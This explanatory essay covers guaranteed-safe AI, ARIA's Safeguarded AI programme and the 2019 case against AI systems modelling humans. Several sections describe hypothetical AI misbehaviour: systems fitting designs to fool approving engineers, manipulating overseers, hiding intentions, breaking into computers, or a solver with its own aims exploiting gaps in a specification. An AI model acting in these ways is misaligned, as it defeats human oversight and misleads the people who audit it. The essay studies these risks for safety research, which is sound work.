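# Where guaranteed-safe AI programmes place human models

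## The parts of a guaranteed-safe system and what counts as a human model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, like those regulators require for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and grouped several existing research agendas under it.

Developers mostly judge AI models by testing them. Evaluators ask a model long lists of questions, and red teams (skilled users who try to provoke bad behaviour) look for faults. These tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, but whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. A guaranteed-safe system would rest instead on a mathematical description of its surroundings, a formal statement of which effects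 on those surroundings are acceptable, and a procedure that establishes how far the system keeps to the statement. Nobody can yet build one from the most capable models. The best-known attempt to build a guaranteed-safe system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification can give a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

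People use the electricity or medicine that a guaranteed-safe system manages, their preferences determine what counts as acceptable, and some of them sign the approval. In a 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for more work on advanced AI that contains no models of humans, partly because a system that models its judges may learn to please them instead of doing the job well. Guaranteed-safe AI might meet that request, since the AI that does the hard searching works on formal mathematics, but this depends on where the models of people end up and what counts as one.

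### The components, on an electricity grid

One application that *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes for ARIA's programme is a controller that balances an electricity grid. Great Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less. Large swings can cause blackouts, and a frequency event on 9 August 2019 affected more than a million customers. The controller reads the frequency every second and orders power stations and batteries to supply more or less power.

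The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the controller's orders affect the grid. Without one, a specification could refer only to the controller's inputs and outputs. Whether an order to raise a power station's output by 200 megawatts is safe depends on demand and on every other station. Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), already uses such a model in its control room. NESO says the model traces the grid's frequency over time after a sudden imbalance, given the demand, the grid's inertia (the energy stored in heavy spinning machinery, which slows any change), the failures that engineers consider credible, and the reserves that respond.

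The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, or it might limit the probability of some event. At the end of 2025 NESO was running the grid so that, by its own calculation, the risk of the frequency dropping below 49.2 hertz was 1 in 23 years. AI researchers usually train systems to maximise a reward, but Dalrymple and colleagues insist that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A controller rewarded for staying close to 50 hertz always has more reward to gain, while one that only has to meet a specification gains nothing by going beyond it.

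The *verifier* establishes how far the controller meets the specification, relative to the world model. It may produce a *certificate*, which is evidence that a simple, trusted program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers by strength from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a finite amount of computing leaves a known remainder unchecked. At level 9, the verifier gives a mathematically sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

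The AI that searches for the policy and its certificate, here called the *solver*, is not one of these components. The 2024 paper refers only to a policy, or to the "core" AI system, and does not specify how it is obtained. On the grid, the policy might be a small neural network running in a control room, while the solver might be a far more powerful system that never sends an order to a power station.

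Dalrymple and colleagues put the components together in their Definition 3.1. An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce between them, under these conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, and so does a bound on probability or an estimate that converges as computation continues.
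3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible errs towards including too many.

More formally, each component has a type. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier V computes or estimates. The system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, and it qualifies as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For the grid, ψ could be the probability that the frequency drops below 49.2 hertz within a year, and the permissible set could be all values below 1/23, or about 0.043.

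The tuple has no separate element for people. What they do has to be represented in m, and what they want in ψ or in the choice of permissible set, which somebody makes outside the mathematics.

### What a certificate proves

A toy grid shows how a certificate works. Let x be the gap between the actual frequency and 50 hertz. Suppose the controller always calls up enough reserve to remove a tenth of the gap each second, and suppose that in the world model nothing else can move the frequency by more than 0.05 hertz in a second. Then the next value of x is

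0.9x + d, where d lies anywhere between −0.05 and +0.05.

The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and +0.5, and the certificate is that band itself, which can be checked by hand. From the upper edge, x = 0.5, the next value is at most 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and the lower edge works the same way. A grid that starts inside the band therefore stays inside it, whatever order the disturbances arrive in.

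Finding a certificate for a real grid is harder, because the grid has thousands of interacting machines and perhaps a neural network controlling them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann suggests that a closed-form proof of stability may be out of reach when a neural network controls a power grid, and proposes training the certificate as well. The classical pattern is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum coming to rest. If it decreases from every state, the system settles. Writing such a function by hand for a large system is hopeless, but a solver can learn one, and checking it takes far less computation than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where recognising the needle is the easy part. For formal proofs, the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written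 code, so people need to understand only that code and not the proof. The solver need not be trustworthy, because a bad certificate fails the check.

The pencil proof covers the toy grid, though, not Britain's. If a real disturbance of 0.08 hertz arrives when x is already at 0.5, x goes to 0.53, which breaks the specification even though the proof is still correct. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With half-hour steps over a year (n = 17,520) and ε of one in a million, the chance that the model fails at some point in the year can reach about 1.7%. If the certified risk inside the model were 1 in 10,000, this upper bound on model failure would be about 170 times larger.

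The proof does not supply ε. Energy regulators already face this problem, and the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), from the British regulator Ofgem, is an example. NESO wanted to run the grid with less inertia, 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds instead of 120, and expected to save about £96 million over the year. It had a simulation, a risk figure and a costed list of options. Ofgem withheld approval, chiefly because NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions, and asked for clearer evidence that the simulations were valid. An independent reviewer, Keith Bell, had found the supporting evidence mostly reasonable but not clear enough to give outsiders confidence in the stated level of risk.

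Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated for guarantees of this kind by arguing that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least sets them out where others can examine them. This is a fair argument against rival methods, but it is less help to a regulator who has to decide whether ε is one in a million or one in a thousand. More practically, they suggest a monitor that compares the running system with its world model. On the toy grid, a frequency jump of more than 0.05 hertz beyond what the controller's orders explain would show that the model had failed, and a simpler backup controller would take over.

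### Probabilities and sets of possibilities

The limit of 0.05 hertz defines a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof covers all of them. This is *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which computer scientists model as nondeterminism. *Bayesian* uncertainty assigns a probability to each possibility. For example, a forecaster might estimate from past winters that a jump above 0.05 hertz happens once in ten million seconds. A world model in the sense of Definition 3.1 can represent both kinds, because it returns a set of probability distributions. If forecasters know only that the chance of a sudden evening surge is between 1 and 3 in 1,000, the guarantee has to hold for every value in that range. Grid planners already combine the two approaches. Ofgem describes NESO's analysis as a discrete list of single events together with a statistical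 summary of simultaneous ones. NESO's policy is to secure the grid against every loss of a single unit but accept some risk from simultaneous failures, because covering them all would double its spending on one type of fast reserve. Covering every possibility in a larger set makes a guarantee harder to prove. If the toy grid's limit rises from 0.05 to 0.06 hertz, the band no longer works as a certificate. Using probabilities makes the proof easier, but somebody has to estimate them.

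### Four kinds of human model

People switching things on and off cause a good part of any disturbance on a grid, so the toy world model already contains an assumption about people. A *human model*, taken broadly, is any representation, learned from data or written by hand, that predicts what people do, want or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant use the term about as broadly, to cover models grounded in expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour and approval, and models of other aspects of human thought or conduct. Because the term is so broad, it helps to distinguish four things.

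A *predictor of behaviour* estimates what people will do. On the grid this is the demand forecast, and probabilistic demand forecasting is among the uses that Dalrymple lists for energy. Such a model can be very simple. The limit of 0.05 hertz, for example, amounts to a prediction that millions of households will never together exceed it, and it contains no psychology. The model needs more detail as the grid changes. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of a project on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, Britain has to connect millions of these devices over the next decade. A controller that relies on them needs some idea of how their owners will respond when the price of power changes.

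The system needs a *representation of preferences* to capture what people want. For the grid, this is the cost that planners assign to a blackout, which they weigh against the cost of preventing it. It may be a single figure that a committee wrote down or a reward function that a machine learned from data. The figure "1 in 23 years" also reflects a preference, because someone had to find that risk tolerable. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate it, and place human models among the procedures. On that view, even a carefully chosen figure for the cost of a blackout is a stand-in for what people actually want.

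A *predictor of approval* estimates what someone will approve, and this can differ from what they prefer. Suppose an engineer trained a model to predict Ofgem's decisions on NESO's annual risk reports. Ofgem approved the first four editions and sent back the fifth. It considered that the fifth met the criteria by which NESO balances cost against risk, and objected mainly to the thin account of its assumptions. The model would favour long, detailed appendices. Those might well go with a safer grid, but an applicant could also write them without making the grid any safer, and a solver that searched for whatever the model scored highly would not favour the appendices that reflected a safer grid.

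Finally, there is *general knowledge of people held in a network's weights*. A large language model's training text includes newspaper reports of the 2019 blackout, regulators' letters, customers' complaints and a great deal of psychology. Nobody built this knowledge as a model of the public, and engineers cannot delete it the way they would delete a demand forecast. Kumar and Garrabrant were considering this source when they judged an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. This matters for the solver because Dalrymple planned to build his system's AI components from pretrained frontier models. Even if such a solver receives only equations about frequency and inertia, it still has the knowledge of people it learned in pretraining.

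In the 2024 paper, one component can hold more than one kind of human model. In its example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues put models of humans, along with "their preferences and objectives", in the world model. They also note that a specification built on learning what a person wants may require assumptions in the world model about how that person's behaviour relates to those wants. The paper therefore does not divide the kinds so that behaviour belongs in the world model, preferences in the specification and approval with the people who approve, and one has to check which component holds which kind in each design.

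## The 2019 case for keeping human models out

In 2019 most engineering work on making advanced AI safe relied on human models. People's values are hard to write down, so researchers planned to have machines learn them from what people say, do or approve. In their post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant named five research programmes with human modelling built into the basic set-up, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out a person's goals by interacting with them. Research without human models was mostly theoretical, and they asked for proposals that engineers could try out. The few existing approaches they listed that did not rely on human models included building AI systems with clear formal specifications, which is the aim of guaranteed-safe AI.

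### The audit argument

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is the design of a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers have an AI system that can design one, and they are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe to use. They run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented cities to test how it handles unfamiliar cases. The designs look sensible, and the system provides arguments and metrics to support them. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

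Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend heavily on whether the system models people. The engineers have no independent measure of whether a design serves the city, so they go by how good it looks to them, which only partly matches how good it is. If the system has learned how the engineers judge, it can fit its designs to their judgement as well as to the city. Their approval is then no longer an independent audit, and they are badly placed to notice where the two differ. If the system knows only about tracks, tunnels and vehicles, a design that looks good to them is better evidence of a good design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where the score of a student who practised on past papers mainly shows skill at passing the test rather than knowledge of the material.

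In a hypothetical example, 10 designs in every 100 are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 9 good designs and 9 bad ones, so half of the approved designs are good. If the system has a good enough model of the engineers that 60% of its bad designs look good to them, they still approve 9 good designs but also approve 54 bad ones, so only about 14% of the approved designs (9 out of 63) are good. To the engineers this would look like progress, because they would be approving 63 designs in 100 instead of 18.

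This calculation holds the share of good designs at 10%, but knowledge of people could raise it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post about testing whether an AI model is aligned (has the aims its developers intended), makes the general point with Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds that an approved item is good equal the odds before the review, multiplied by the ratio of the approval rate for good items to the rate for bad ones. The transit designs start at odds of 1 to 9. Approval rates of 90% for good designs and 10% for bad ones bring the odds to even, while rates of 90% and 60% bring them only to 1 to 6. If knowledge of people also raised the share of good designs to 40%, the odds would be even with the 90% and 60% rates.

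| What the system knows about | Good designs per 100 | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Transit and its judges | 10 | 9 | 54 | 14% |
| Transit, its judges and its passengers | 40 | 36 | 36 | 50% |

A rise of that size is not absurd for a transit system, since knowing where people live and how far they will walk to a station should help a designer. But the damage in the middle row comes from knowledge of judges, not passengers. In the grid's terms, a predictor of behaviour improves the design, while a predictor of approval mainly makes the design more likely to be approved. A system divided into components might be able to include the first without the second.

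### Approval inside and outside the system

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that removing human models does not solve the whole problem. If the engineers find a flaw in a design, they reject it, debug the system and look at what the next version produces. After many rounds, they may accept a design because it is good or because they overlook its flaws. Kumar and Garrabrant call this *outer-loop optimisation*. With *in-loop optimisation*, the system itself optimises for approval, using its model of the people who will judge the design. They regard this as much more dangerous because the pressure is stronger and acts more often. For example, a solver could test thousands of designs against a learned model of the engineers before the engineers had read one.

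*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) draws a similar contrast for training AI models, with the same starting numbers as the transit example. Suppose that 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Developers who discard each model that fails, and train a new one by another method picked at random, end up with an aligned model half the time. Developers who train the model to pass the test probably end up with an aligned one only about 10% of the time, because MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small adjustment to pass, which training would find. He compares the first approach to stopping strangers in the street until one can translate a sentence, which will probably find a French speaker. He compares the second to putting up a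 poster offering a fortune for the translation, which will attract people who look it up.

The 50% figure assumes that each new attempt is independent of the last. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that the same people with the same ideas usually produce all the attempts, so each failure is evidence that the next attempt will be bad too. In the transit example, suppose half of all design teams produce good designs 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 10%, and a team's first design, if it passes, is still good half the time. But a team whose first ten designs all failed is probably one that never produces good designs, and if its eleventh passes, the chance that it is good is only about 19%. People approving a world model or a specification would therefore want to know how many earlier drafts had been sent back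 to the drafters.

### Manipulation

The audit argument covers outputs that people plan to inspect. Kumar and Garrabrant extend it to actions an AI system might take that nobody planned to inspect, such as breaking into supposedly secure computers, hiding its intentions, or manipulating the people in charge of it. A good psychological model makes all of these easier, because the system can use it to predict what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will miss. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites two studies in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people, which is some experimental evidence that seeking approval can lead to manipulation.

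Kumar and Garrabrant present manipulation as a risk from bugs. Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI may implement it slightly wrong, so they should prefer a design that would remain safe despite small errors. On this view, a system that models people accurately is a bad choice, because a small error could turn it into one that uses the same model to manipulate them.

How easily a bug could turn a human model into a manipulator depends on the kind of model. A formula that predicts evening electricity demand from the temperature is a human model in the broad sense, but no plausible bug would make it manipulative. A predictor of what a regulator will approve would need much less alteration, because a system that can predict approval can also search for whatever will get it. The argument also applies to a large network's general knowledge of people, which includes persuasion and deception.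 It is therefore a stronger reason to keep approval predictors and general knowledge of people out of a solver than to keep demand forecasts out of a world model.

The post covers three further risks more briefly. If an AI system accurately represents people's values and cares about them, outsiders could use threats against it. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses as "mind crime". Because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

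### The condition on who writes the specification

A system with no human model has to be told what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant say their position requires a way to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that are independent of humans, "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". A guaranteed-safe system has to meet this condition to count as avoiding human models.

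On the electricity grid, engineers meet the condition if they write the permitted frequency band by hand, or if they use a program that calculates from turbine physics which frequencies would damage the machinery. They fail it if they ask a large language model to propose the band from their notes, even if it proposes the same band they would have written. This follows from the audit argument, because somebody has to approve the proposed band, and a drafting model that can predict what engineers find convincing can produce bad specifications that look good. The transit calculation then applies to specifications as it did to designs.

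The requirement that the task be independent of humans is harder to interpret. Unlike a frequency band, a limit on how many households may lose power refers to people, and a world model that contains a demand forecast predicts what they will do. A strict reading would rule out most useful applications, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even the transit task seems difficult to specify without modelling people at all. A looser reading would allow a task to involve people, provided that the system doing the search has no model of how they think and judge. The audit argument supports the looser reading, because a passenger count does not help a system get a bad design past an engineer.

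Kumar and Garrabrant also advise developers to decide early whether modelling humans is a good idea, and then to do it either very well or not at all. This advice suits a single system better than a divided one, whose developers can make the decision separately for each component.

### The difficulties they admit

Kumar and Garrabrant did not regard their arguments as decisive, and they list four difficulties with avoiding human models.

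The condition leaves people with a lot of work. Explicit specifications usually omit things people care about, which is one reason researchers wanted machines to infer the goal. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling humans. If people have to do that step alone, the solver can only work on problems they have managed to formalise.

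A system without human models may also be hard to use well. Kumar and Garrabrant do not know how the owners of a superhuman theorem prover would use it to bring about a better future, and they doubt that giving everyone access to it would be enough. Competing systems that model people might perform better, because some human abilities worth copying may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

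The remaining difficulty is that information about people leaks into tasks that seem unrelated to them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Paul Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* (2021) considers an AI system trained to answer questions, which might learn either to answer honestly or to predict what a person would say. Hiding facts about people from the system would make prediction harder, but Christiano thought some leakage inevitable, because human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He was also uneasy about "security through obscurity", where safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He strongly preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans, though he acknowledged that hiding information would break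 his arguments for why the problem is hard, and that he might return to it if other approaches failed.

### Shah's objection about oversight

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant in a recorded conversation on 28 February 2021. Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models means giving up human oversight of how a system reasons, and that this oversight could make AI much safer.

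The objection depends on a difference between feedback on results and feedback on process. An engineer who gives feedback on results might check whether a proposed transistor works, which tells the system very little about the engineer. An engineer who gives feedback on process judges whether the reasoning that led to the transistor was sound. Nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of human judgement, so a system that learns to satisfy this feedback also learns about its overseers.

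Shah began the conversation believing that how much an AI system learns about people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback. He expected a physics system to learn little about people however its developers trained it, and a marketing system to learn a lot. Garrabrant persuaded him that oversight brings in information about people even when the task does not. Shah then guessed, with numbers he admitted to making up, that feedback on process would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten and add about 1% to that in a marketing system. He still wanted the feedback because, without it, developers would have to let a system discover general reasoning through something like evolution, when it could learn much more easily from people.

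Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. A system that discovers reasoning for itself may reason in ways people cannot follow. A system that learns from human overseers has to model them, and its developers may be unable to tell whether it is using that model to help the overseers or to manipulate them. He thought 20 years of serious effort might let researchers distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing manipulation from legitimate reasoning about people. This had become his main reason for avoiding human models, and he said it was missing from the 2019 post. He did not claim to know which risk was larger, and he wanted research on both because he was not satisfied with any existing plan.

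Shah accepted that a system without human models might be the safer choice while AI is only somewhat more capable than people. He feared such a system more at much higher capability, because a system seeking more resources would have a reason to learn about people, could do so quickly, and might then act against them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. Both thought the approach without human models was unlikely to work, and Shah was only slightly more pessimistic than Garrabrant. They differed mainly on the alternative. Shah thought an approach using human oversight was likely to succeed, with chances more than a hundred times higher than the approach without human models, while Garrabrant knew of no plan he thought likely to work.

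When the audience asked how to build an AI system without modelling people, Garrabrant pointed to tasks that a computer could in principle solve by brute force, such as Go. He also imagined people specifying an engineering problem inside a physics simulation as precisely as the rules of Go. A solver that searches for a policy within a formal world model does much the same thing, and Shah's objection is somewhat weaker there. If the solver reaches a false certificate by reasoning that nobody can follow, a simple checker will still reject it. The checker does not cover anything else the solver might do while it runs, and it does not show whether the specification was right.

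## How the Safeguarded AI programme divided the work, 2022 to 2026

The plan that became ARIA's programme also started from a program that plays Go, DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of a game and then uses that model to plan its moves. In December 2022 Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, proposed a similar separation in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, for an AI system that could help end the period of acute risk from advanced AI. One part of the system would learn a world model from scientific data and find out what people want, another would use the results to plan, and a third would act in real time.

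### The roles in the 2022 plan

In the post, specialised AI services do most of the work, and people handle the review and the final decision. The table lists the main roles. Its last column, which is not from the post, shows what each role would have to know about people.

| Role | What it does | What it would have to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting system | Helps people's representatives agree which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation | What the representatives care about |
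| Modellers | AI services that write descriptive models of the world for people to review | How people understand the world, and what would surprise them |
| Elicitors | AI services that help people state what they want in the formal language of the world model | What people want, and what they would disapprove of |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Searches for policies by trial and error inside the world model, under different weightings of the formal preferences | Only what the world model and the preferences contain |
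| Verified simulator | Works out how the current policy could go wrong, so that the search can correct it | Only what the world model contains |
| Bargaining solver | Calculates how much each stakeholder gains from each policy, and picks one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off | Each stakeholder's formal preferences |
| Review process | Gives stakeholders reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then takes a collective decision, for example by weighted majority | What the stakeholders need to read in order to decide |

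Two version-control systems, like those programmers use for code, record each edit to the world model and the preferences, along with its review status. The preferences depend on the world model because people state them in its terms. If the modellers started counting electricity meters instead of households, somebody would have to rewrite a limit on how many households may lose power.

Modellers and elicitors also look for faults. Dalrymple wanted some elicitors to search for outcomes that satisfy the stated preferences but that people would strongly disapprove of. If residents had asked only for a stable grid frequency, such an elicitor might show them a plan that keeps it stable by cutting off the same town every evening. Finding that plan requires predicting the residents' disapproval, so the elicitor contains a predictor of approval, the kind of human model that causes the harm in the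 transit example. Here the predictor helps people notice a bad specification, but an elicitor with this ability could probably also get people to accept one.

In a footnote, Dalrymple calls the formal world model the "sole source of information for the central model-based RL optimizer". He was explaining why a policy that tampers with its sensors would fail verification, and he does not mention human models there. But the arrangement would limit the optimiser's information about people to what the modellers and elicitors had written down. On the grid, for example, it would have the information that demand rises in the evening, but nothing about how an Ofgem official reads a report unless somebody had put that into the world model.

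The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- People can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose.
- A set of features that people understand can capture most of what safety requires.
- Verifying trained policies against such a model can become feasible soon enough to matter.
- Limiting how far ahead the AI plans can stop it from locking in permanent outcomes.

Dalrymple found all four plausible. He also argued that if one failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for verification, because a missing proof would be obvious. It is less convincing for the world model, because experts could understand every line and still not notice what it leaves out. A commenter on the post pointed out that anything capable of finding the policy also puts "adversarial pressure on your theorem".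 A strong search can exploit a gap in the world model even if it has no information about people.

### The gatekeeper workflow, box by box

In a note added in March 2024, Dalrymple called the post largely outdated by his thesis for ARIA. In the thesis, Dalrymple keeps the separation between modelling and planning, but builds every AI component from the same starting point, a pretrained frontier model. Developers would copy this model several times and train each copy for a different job. Together the copies and the people who work with them form what he calls a *gatekeeper*, which lets an autonomous AI system operate only within agreed limits. A diagram in the thesis sets out the workflow, which would run roughly like this on an electricity grid:

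1. **Deliberation about risk.** A group of people discusses risks and benefits with one fine-tuned copy of the frontier model. The copy turns the discussion into *patches*, which are proposed changes to a formal specification. Residents, hospitals and engineers might settle in this way how often they would tolerate a large blackout.
2. **Modelling.** Trusted groups of experts hold a similar dialogue with another copy, which writes patches to the mathematical model. Further copies draft patches from scientific papers and from data, such as records of past frequency swings.
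3. **Human review.** Every patch goes into a version-control system, where people audit it. The result is the full safety specification, including a family I of conditions in which the controller might have to start work.
4. **Search.** A training loop turns another copy of the frontier model into a controller that is easy to verify, while a proof search looks for a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
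5. **Checking.** A formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate.
6. **Deployment.** If the checker accepts, the controller is ready for use. In his text, Dalrymple adds a "sociotechnical gate", where groups of stakeholders use the computed guarantee to decide whether to go ahead.

The certificate has to establish that, for every condition C in I, the probability of an unsafe outcome starting from C is at most p%. This is stricter than requiring a good average. Suppose p is 1, and one rare combination of power station failures, which occurs in 1 of every 1,000 starts, always ends in a blackout. A test that samples starting conditions at random would estimate the controller's failure rate at about 0.1% and pass it. The proof would fail, because the probability of a blackout from that condition is 100%. The training loop could then add the condition to the controller's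 training data, which is one of the methods Dalrymple suggests.

The guarantee covers only the conditions in I, which the drafting models help to write in steps 1 and 2. If neither the models nor the reviewers include a cold evening when an interconnector to France has failed, no certificate will cover it.

The 2024 workflow also gives the solver a source of knowledge about people outside the formal world model. The 2022 optimiser was to learn only from that model. In the thesis, both the proof search and the controller begin as copies of a frontier model and inherit its knowledge of people. Dalrymple did expect developers to compress the controller, for example by pruning (removing connections from the network) or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate it). Compression might remove some of the knowledge of people, but he proposed it to make verification easier.

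### Which models may be superhuman

The diagram has two labels for the copies' capability, "roughly human-level" and "potentially strongly superhuman". The first is a limit on the drafting models. In the thesis, Dalrymple describes the AI assistants that help write world models as human-level or nearly so, supervised by human experts. Dalrymple's programme made the division more explicit in a call for proposals in April 2025. The caption to the call's diagram describes "(sub-)human-level" assistants that help experts write world models and specifications, and contrasts them with a "highly-advanced" AI that is unsafe to deploy directly but can produce both the solutions and the certificates inside a secure box.

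The proof checker catches a solver's mistakes, but no program can check whether a specification matches what people want. The drafting models' work therefore depends on human reviewers, who could miss faults in patches written by a model far more capable than they are. This is an inference from the workflow, but it fits Dalrymple's requirement that teams of people audit the mathematical models before anyone treats them as the ground truth for certification.

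The limit is on general capability, though, not knowledge of people. A human-level assistant that can hold a conversation about risk presumably understands its listeners about as well as a person does, and people can talk a committee into a bad decision. These drafting models therefore do not meet Kumar and Garrabrant's condition on who may write the specification. ARIA justifies the division by the danger of advanced AI and the need for trustworthy world models, and its documents do not present the division as a way of keeping human models out.

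"Roughly human-level" is also hard to apply to a real model. An assistant might be worse than an engineer at reading a circuit diagram but much better at finding a phrase that a committee will accept. Its average ability would then be within the limit, but the ability that matters most for the audit would exceed it.

The April 2025 caption also adds a requirement that the solver's certificates show the solution to be both correct and unique, relative to the world model and the specification. The caption gives no reason for requiring uniqueness, but a likely one is to prevent a solver with aims of its own from choosing among correct solutions. On the toy grid, many controllers keep the frequency inside the band, and a correctness proof would admit any of them. The solver could pick the one that best served its aims, and the checker would accept it. Meeting the uniqueness requirement would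 take a lot of work, because people would have to write a specification exact enough to settle every detail they might otherwise leave open.

Dalrymple loosened some requirements in a later text of the thesis, still numbered 1.1. It accepts estimates that are only certain to become correct as computation continues, provided that they include an adversarial search for bad cases. The certificate would then be a record of a randomised calculation. A program would check that the record is valid and that the random numbers match a public source. Using a public source would prevent a solver from drawing its own random numbers repeatedly until the risk looked low.

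### An organisation to hold the solver

The programme reserved £18 million of its £59 million for a single organisation that would do the machine learning for the drafting models and the solver. It first offered up to £1 million in total to as many as five teams, to spend three and a half months each preparing a full proposal. It opened the competition for the main award in June 2025 and described its aim as a "secure production facility" that would contain frontier AI and release only narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. The organisation had to be a UK-based non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and a board committed to serving society at large. Companies and universities could set up such a body but could not hold the award themselves. Applicants also needed commitments of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

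These conditions reflect a risk that Dalrymple raised in the 2024 thesis. A method for building AI that provably meets any specification will also work for specifications that leave out the people affected, or for malicious ones, so it matters a great deal who writes and approves the specification.

Dalrymple's programme changed its plan for who would control the release of new systems. The 2024 thesis put the sociotechnical gate inside the machine-learning area. The later text moved this work to the tooling area, where two to four teams of social scientists would design ways for stakeholders to deliberate and decide, and would publish their work openly. In the April 2025 call, the programme wanted these teams to test the machine-learning organisation's own process for making go/no-go decisions. At least in that call, the stakeholders who were to decide in the first version had become outside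 critics of a decision made by the organisation holding the solver.

### The change of course

The programme never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple explains why in an interview ARIA published on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities the award was meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues that they would probably choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately, and its chief executive agreed. The programme would instead build better modelling and verification tools that other people's models could use.

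ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals provides some evidence for Dalrymple's expectation. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. In each task, an AI model must write a program and prove that it satisfies the specification. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. These are respectable scores for work that used to take experts years. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years, or about one person-year per 340 lines.

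The benchmark shows that general models are becoming useful solvers without special training, which supports cancelling that half of the award. But because the benchmark supplies the specifications, it does not test whether the models can help people write specifications that match their intent. The cancelled organisation was supposed to work on that as well.

The revised thesis of May 2026 made the new direction formal. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, reports in it that the £18 million went to tooling. The programme dropped its separate machine-learning area, leaving tooling and applications. She also writes that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. In the original plan, that consensus would have led countries to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees. The programme now aims to make society more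 resilient to existing AI, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA explains on the programme's page that it dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications such as energy because progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This undermines a large part of the case for a secure facility. Containing a solver protects people from that solver, but if anyone can buy access to a similar model, attackers can use it whether or not the facility exists.

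ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity. Three to six "Blue Teams", with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, would build security software with machine-checked proofs, and an independent "Red Team" would try to break it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and verifying, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA says the Red Team is needed because a proof eliminates bugs relative to a specification, which may itself be incomplete.

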